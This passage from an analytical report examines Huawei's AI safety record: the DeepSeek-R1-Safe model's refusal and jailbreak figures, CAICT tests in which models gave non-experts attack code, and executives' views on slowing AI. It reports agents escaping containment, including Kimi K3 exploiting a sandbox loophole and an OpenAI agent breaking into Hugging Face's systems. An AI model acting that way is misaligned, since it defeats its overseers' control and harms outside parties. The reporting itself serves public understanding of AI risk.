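Independent testers could fill this gap. CAICT, for example, tested 15 open-source coding models in 2025, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. Non-experts got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and CAICT rated nine models as medium risk and two as high risk. The models came from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, so the results don't cover Pangu.

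None of this proves that Huawei broke its promise. The company may be testing every Pangu model thoroughly and sharing the results only with customers or regulators, which the testing commitment allows. But a customer who wants to know how Pangu behaves under attack needs to see those results, because Huawei's signature on the commitments doesn't provide that information.

### DeepSeek-R1-Safe

Huawei's most concrete public work on model safety is DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a modified version of DeepSeek's open-source reasoning model R1 that Huawei and Zhejiang University presented in September 2025. They retrained R1 using 1,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, and DeepSeek was not directly involved, according to Business Today (2025). They used post-training, which is further training of a model that has already learned its general abilities. The aim was to make the model refuse harmful requests without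 making it worse at other tasks.

The second part seems to have worked, since TechRepublic's *Huawei Unveils 'Safe' DeepSeek Model to Meet China's AI Rules* reported that the new model scored within 1% of the original on tests of knowledge and mathematics.

The model blocked nearly 100% of harmful requests when users made them openly, but only about 40% when users tried to get round the restrictions. Huawei gave it an overall security score of 83%, as much as 15% better than the original R1 and a rival model from Alibaba. That score depends heavily on the mix of questions. If it is a simple average across both kinds of test, roughly seven in ten questions were open requests. The 40% figure is more relevant to a determined attacker, and it means that most attempts to get round the restrictions succeed.

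Business Today lists three things that Huawei wanted the model to avoid: politically sensitive discussions, toxic speech and encouraging illegal activity. Most AI companies would recognise the last two as safety goals, but the first is largely a matter of obeying Chinese content rules. Business Today reports the near-perfect result for politically sensitive content, while TechRepublic reports it for 14 types of threat. Political content is probably one of the 14, but without separate scores it is impossible to tell how much of the model's success came from political censorship and how much from preventing other harm.

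This emphasis is common in China. According to Concordia AI, a November 2025 CAICT report found that Chinese safety tests focus on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign tests pay more attention to frontier risks and malicious intentions. All three of Huawei's goals concern what a model tells its users, so a model that fully meets them could still delete a company's files when working as an agent.

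DeepSeek-R1-Safe does count towards the research commitment, and Huawei deserves some credit for releasing the unflattering 40% figure along with the good ones. The release also shows that Huawei can run this kind of test and is willing to publish the results. Customers would learn far more about the models Huawei sells them if it published the same figures for Pangu.

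## Does Huawei think advanced AI is dangerous enough to slow down?

Judging by what Eric Xu said in September 2026, Huawei does not seem to think advanced AI is dangerous enough to slow down, at least for China and for now. Xu suggested that Chinese developers don't yet have models powerful enough for them to see the dangers American companies report, and that they should speed up. He also said the industry must balance progress against risk, and he left open whether Chinese companies might later share the Americans' worries.

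### What Xu said

Xu, a deputy chairman of the board and rotating chairman, answered journalists' questions on 17 September at Huawei Connect, the company's annual conference in Shanghai. Liao Heng, chief scientist of Huawei's chip arm HiSilicon, answered them with him. Most of the questions were about a new way of linking a million processors into one computer.

One journalist asked for Huawei's view of recent calls by leading American AI companies to slow down. Five days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay calling for a coordinated slowdown in frontier AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. Jensen Huang of Nvidia disagreed, calling the conflict between safety and speed false, according to IT Home's *华为徐直军回应"美国同行呼吁放缓AI开发"* (2026).

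Huawei (2026) published its own English account of the session on 30 September. In it, Xu says that most Chinese models are open-source, so outsiders can see roughly how advanced they are. Xu says American companies have more computing power and perhaps only they know how advanced their models are, so people in China may feel the risks less strongly. Xu argues that Chinese developers need to speed up until they can feel the risks too, and then "maybe they will feel the same" as the Americans. Xu adds that the bottom line is to ensure "AI for good, not AI for evil".

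The published versions differ in how firm Xu sounds. Reuters' *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet* (2026) reports Xu saying that Chinese developers "may need to speed up". Huawei's English text omits the "may". In China Economic Net's Chinese summary, *华为开创AI时代计算架构* (2026), Xu says that China as a whole still has to speed up. The version with "may" is probably closest to what journalists heard, since Reuters published it the same day.

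The journalist had asked for the company's view, and Huawei published Xu's reply in two languages, so it is more than his private opinion. But it was a short answer at a press event about chips, and it doesn't commit Huawei to anything.

Xu's argument has roughly three steps:

1. Some dangers become visible only when a model is capable enough.
2. Chinese models have not reached that level.
3. Chinese developers should therefore advance faster, and manage the risks as they appear.

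The words "as they appear" are an interpretation. Xu spoke of balance, but he didn't say how a developer would recognise that a model had become dangerous, or what the developer should do then.

### Do the dangers appear only in the strongest models?

Some risks probably do depend on how capable a model is. A model that loses track of a task after a few minutes is unlikely to escape from a test environment and attack another company's computers. Stan (2026), in *'Speed up their pace'* for The Next Web, reports that Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, made much the same point to the Wall Street Journal. Qian said AI was advancing faster in the United States, so people in American labs "may see more dangerous things" than their Chinese counterparts. This supports Xu's explanation of why the two countries see the risks differently, but not his advice to go faster.

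Other dangers don't require a frontier model. In CAICT's 2025 tests, even non-experts got working attack code from open-source Chinese models. So developers can't assume a model is harmless just because stronger ones exist.

A person had to ask for the attack code in those tests, so they are weaker evidence about loss of control, which is a large part of what worries the American companies. Huawei already discusses AI-assisted cyberattacks in its 2025 annual report, so Xu was presumably not denying that Chinese companies face this kind of risk. His argument makes more sense if it is about systems that act against their developers' wishes.

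### Are Chinese models still behind?

The shortage of computing power is the best evidence that they are. Xu told the same journalists that Huawei can't make enough AI equipment to meet Chinese demand. American export controls restrict what Chinese companies can buy elsewhere. In November 2026 Tencent said its next model would be late, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten*. Huawei's own models have had trouble too. DIGITIMES's *Huawei's PanguLM comeback hinges on Richard Yu after credibility hit* (2026) described Huawei's efforts to restore Pangu's reputation.

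But by July 2026, Chinese models such as Zhipu's GLM-5.2 were rapidly catching up with the frontier, as Shen reported in the South China Morning Post article *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (2026).

The faster Chinese models catch up, the less certain Xu's second step is. However, a model's overall performance doesn't show whether it can work unsupervised for days, break into a network or hide what it is doing. Zhipu's progress also doesn't show that the Pangu models Huawei sells are equally strong.

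The behaviour of Chinese models acting as agents is more relevant. Thorbecke (2026) gives two examples in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, a column critical of Xu's position. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, exploited a loophole in its sandbox (a closed testing environment) during a cyber security test, according to the American company Frontier Security. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and his co-authors also warn in a company paper that the behaviour of agents can be "untrustworthy".

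The incident that did most to start the debate was an American one in July 2026, when an OpenAI agent left its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Kimi case seems less serious, but it is the same type of failure. At least some people in China can already see the risk that Xu thought they might not see.

Xu's wording also doesn't distinguish between a risk that doesn't exist and one that nobody has noticed. CAICT found in 2025 that Chinese safety tests concentrate on whether models comply with domestic laws and values. A developer that runs few tests for loss of control could have a dangerous model and not be alarmed. Similarly, Thorbecke reports that Qian has argued that many in the West underestimate China's progress in research on AI that improves itself, partly because Chinese researchers describe it in different terms.

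Even if Xu is right about the present, the gap may not last. At the same session, Liao said China already had three or four top-tier AI developers. He expected it to have six or seven frontier labs within two years, all aiming to train models with 10 to 40 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns. He put today's foundation models at around 5 trillion. On that timetable, Chinese developers have perhaps two years to prepare for the risks that Xu says they may not feel yet.

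### Does it follow that they should speed up?

There is a reasonable case for Xu's position. Researchers learn a lot about a dangerous behaviour by studying a model that shows it, but Chinese researchers can't examine the unreleased models behind the American warnings, so they have to rely on their competitors' word. A slowdown while the Americans were ahead might also lock in their lead. Xu didn't make this last argument, but Thorbecke writes that Beijing sees the calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back.

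Some Chinese coverage was sympathetic. Kuai Keji's *美国巨头们呼吁放缓AI开发* (2026) cited unnamed industry commentators who thought that catching up first and managing risk later suited China's stage of development. This goes further than Xu's position in Huawei's account, which is to do both at once.

But a developer can prepare for a risk before encountering it. American companies publish reports on some of their incidents, and OpenAI said in the week of Xu's remarks that it would regularly disclose unexpected model behaviour. A Chinese lab could use those reports to design its own tests before training a stronger model. Huawei's own 2018 white paper recommended building in protection against failures that nobody had predicted, which implies that safeguards should be in place before anyone feels the danger.

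Open release makes waiting riskier, because a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers but can't recall one that people have downloaded. If the company discovers a dangerous ability after an open release, it may be too late to manage the risk "as it appears".

Xu makes a stronger point when he says that open models make Chinese progress easier to see, since outsiders can test them. But outsiders still can't see what a company is developing internally. In *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, an analysis for the American Enterprise Institute, Fedasiuk (2026) also thinks China's most powerful models are unlikely to remain freely downloadable. If he is right, Chinese development could become harder to observe just as it reaches the level Xu was talking about.

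Thorbecke objects more broadly that accelerating is wrong for both countries, and points out that China already has nearly 1,000 large language models and is investing heavily in agents. She would prefer the two countries to slow the race and let their companies and researchers exchange safety information directly. That would address Xu's complaint about American secrecy without Chinese labs having to reproduce every danger themselves.

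Chinese officials have also emphasized control more than Xu did. On 15 September, when a journalist asked about Amodei's proposal, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the faster AI advances, the more promptly countries must improve their measures against loss of control. Zhengzhijian's *我们不能因为有风险而放弃人工智能的发展* (2026) reports his answer alongside a regional party leader's advice to press both the accelerator and the brake. The day before Guo spoke, China released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. According to Thorbecke, the framework describes a "self-accelerating trend" in AI and calls for vigilance over whether it could exceed human control. One commentary on a Chongqing government news site, Hualong's *告别野蛮生长，AI降速并非坏事* (2026), argued that slowing AI down was no bad thing.

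Xu's answer is therefore compatible with the official line, but it leaves out most of the part about the brake.

Huawei has a commercial interest in whether AI development slows down, because it sells the chips and cloud services on which Chinese companies would train stronger models. Xu expected large-scale supply of its new training machines to begin at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Demand already exceeds what Huawei can produce, so a modest slowdown might not reduce its sales much at first, but a lasting one would threaten the market it is expanding to serve. This interest is a reason to examine Xu's argument carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong, just as Anthropic's lead doesn't make Amodei's argument wrong.

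### The "last technological revolution"

In the 2025 annual report, Meng Wanzhou used the remark that AI may be the last technological transformation to make a business argument, not to give a warning.

It is also fair to treat this idea as company strategy, not just her personal view, because two other senior leaders have repeated it and one of them called it Huawei's "current assumption". Guo Ping, chairman of the supervisory board, used those words in a September 2026 talk to newly hired graduates and said the company needed to gain a competitive advantage from the assumption. *Huawei's Big Bets on Becoming Nvidia* (Zhou, 2026) summarises the talk, which Huawei released through its Xinsheng staff forum. *Globalny potentat pokazał plany i prognozy związane z rozwojem sztucznej inteligencji* (Gazeta Prawna, 2026) reports that David Wang (Wang Tao), another of the rotating chairmen, used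 the same idea that month.

The assumption that no later technology will matter as much could equally support caution, since mistakes with this one could be unusually hard to correct. Guo instead drew commercial conclusions. He said that Huawei's goal in computing was to become Nvidia, and that its main strength was helping customers build and run excellent models, more than having its own. He also called world-class agents "an important opportunity for us", according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Sees AI as Major Growth Opportunity, Supervisory Board Chief Says*.

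Ren Zhengfei has been less definite. In 2025 he told participants in the ICPC, a university programming contest, that "even if we don't know where technology will take us", people can still explore and move ahead together (*A Library Talk in the Lecture Hall at the Lianqiu Lake Campus*). He was encouraging students, so the remark is weak evidence of a company policy on AI risk.

### What Huawei wants from governments

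Huawei's clearest recent request concerns trade. At the September session, a journalist asked how China and the United States should cooperate on AI. According to the Chinese summary, Xu replied that Chinese entrepreneurs all wanted the two countries to coexist peacefully, and that governments should not interfere with market competition. He complained that companies could not buy or sell what they wanted. Given the question, he was almost certainly objecting to restrictions such as export controls, so it would be unfair to quote him as an opponent of safety regulation.

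Xu still saw a role for government in the industry. He said that the Chinese government, the domestic industry and Huawei should all push for full self-sufficiency across the semiconductor supply chain.

Huawei also wants organisations to adopt AI faster. In June 2026, Zhou Yuefeng, the head of Huawei Cloud, called for quicker adoption of public cloud services as a foundation for AI, according to Ma (2026) in *Huawei Cloud champions public cloud as key to AI*. At Huawei Connect in 2025, enterprise sales chief Leo Chen said in *Breaking New Ground to Industrial Intelligence* that nobody was asking why they should use AI any more and that "the real question is how" to use it.

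Huawei called for new laws and standards on safety in 2019, and it still helps write standards. But in his answer about slowing down, Xu did not ask for a safety law, a mandatory test or an international agreement.

Huawei may have to be more specific about its position on risk because of AI agents. Reuters reported that the company forecasts as many as 900 billion active agents by 2035, responsible for more than 90% of the world's AI processing traffic, and that it has named agent security and privacy as crucial technologies. China is drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Any proposals Huawei makes for that standard would be better evidence of how seriously it takes these risks than one answer at a press conference.
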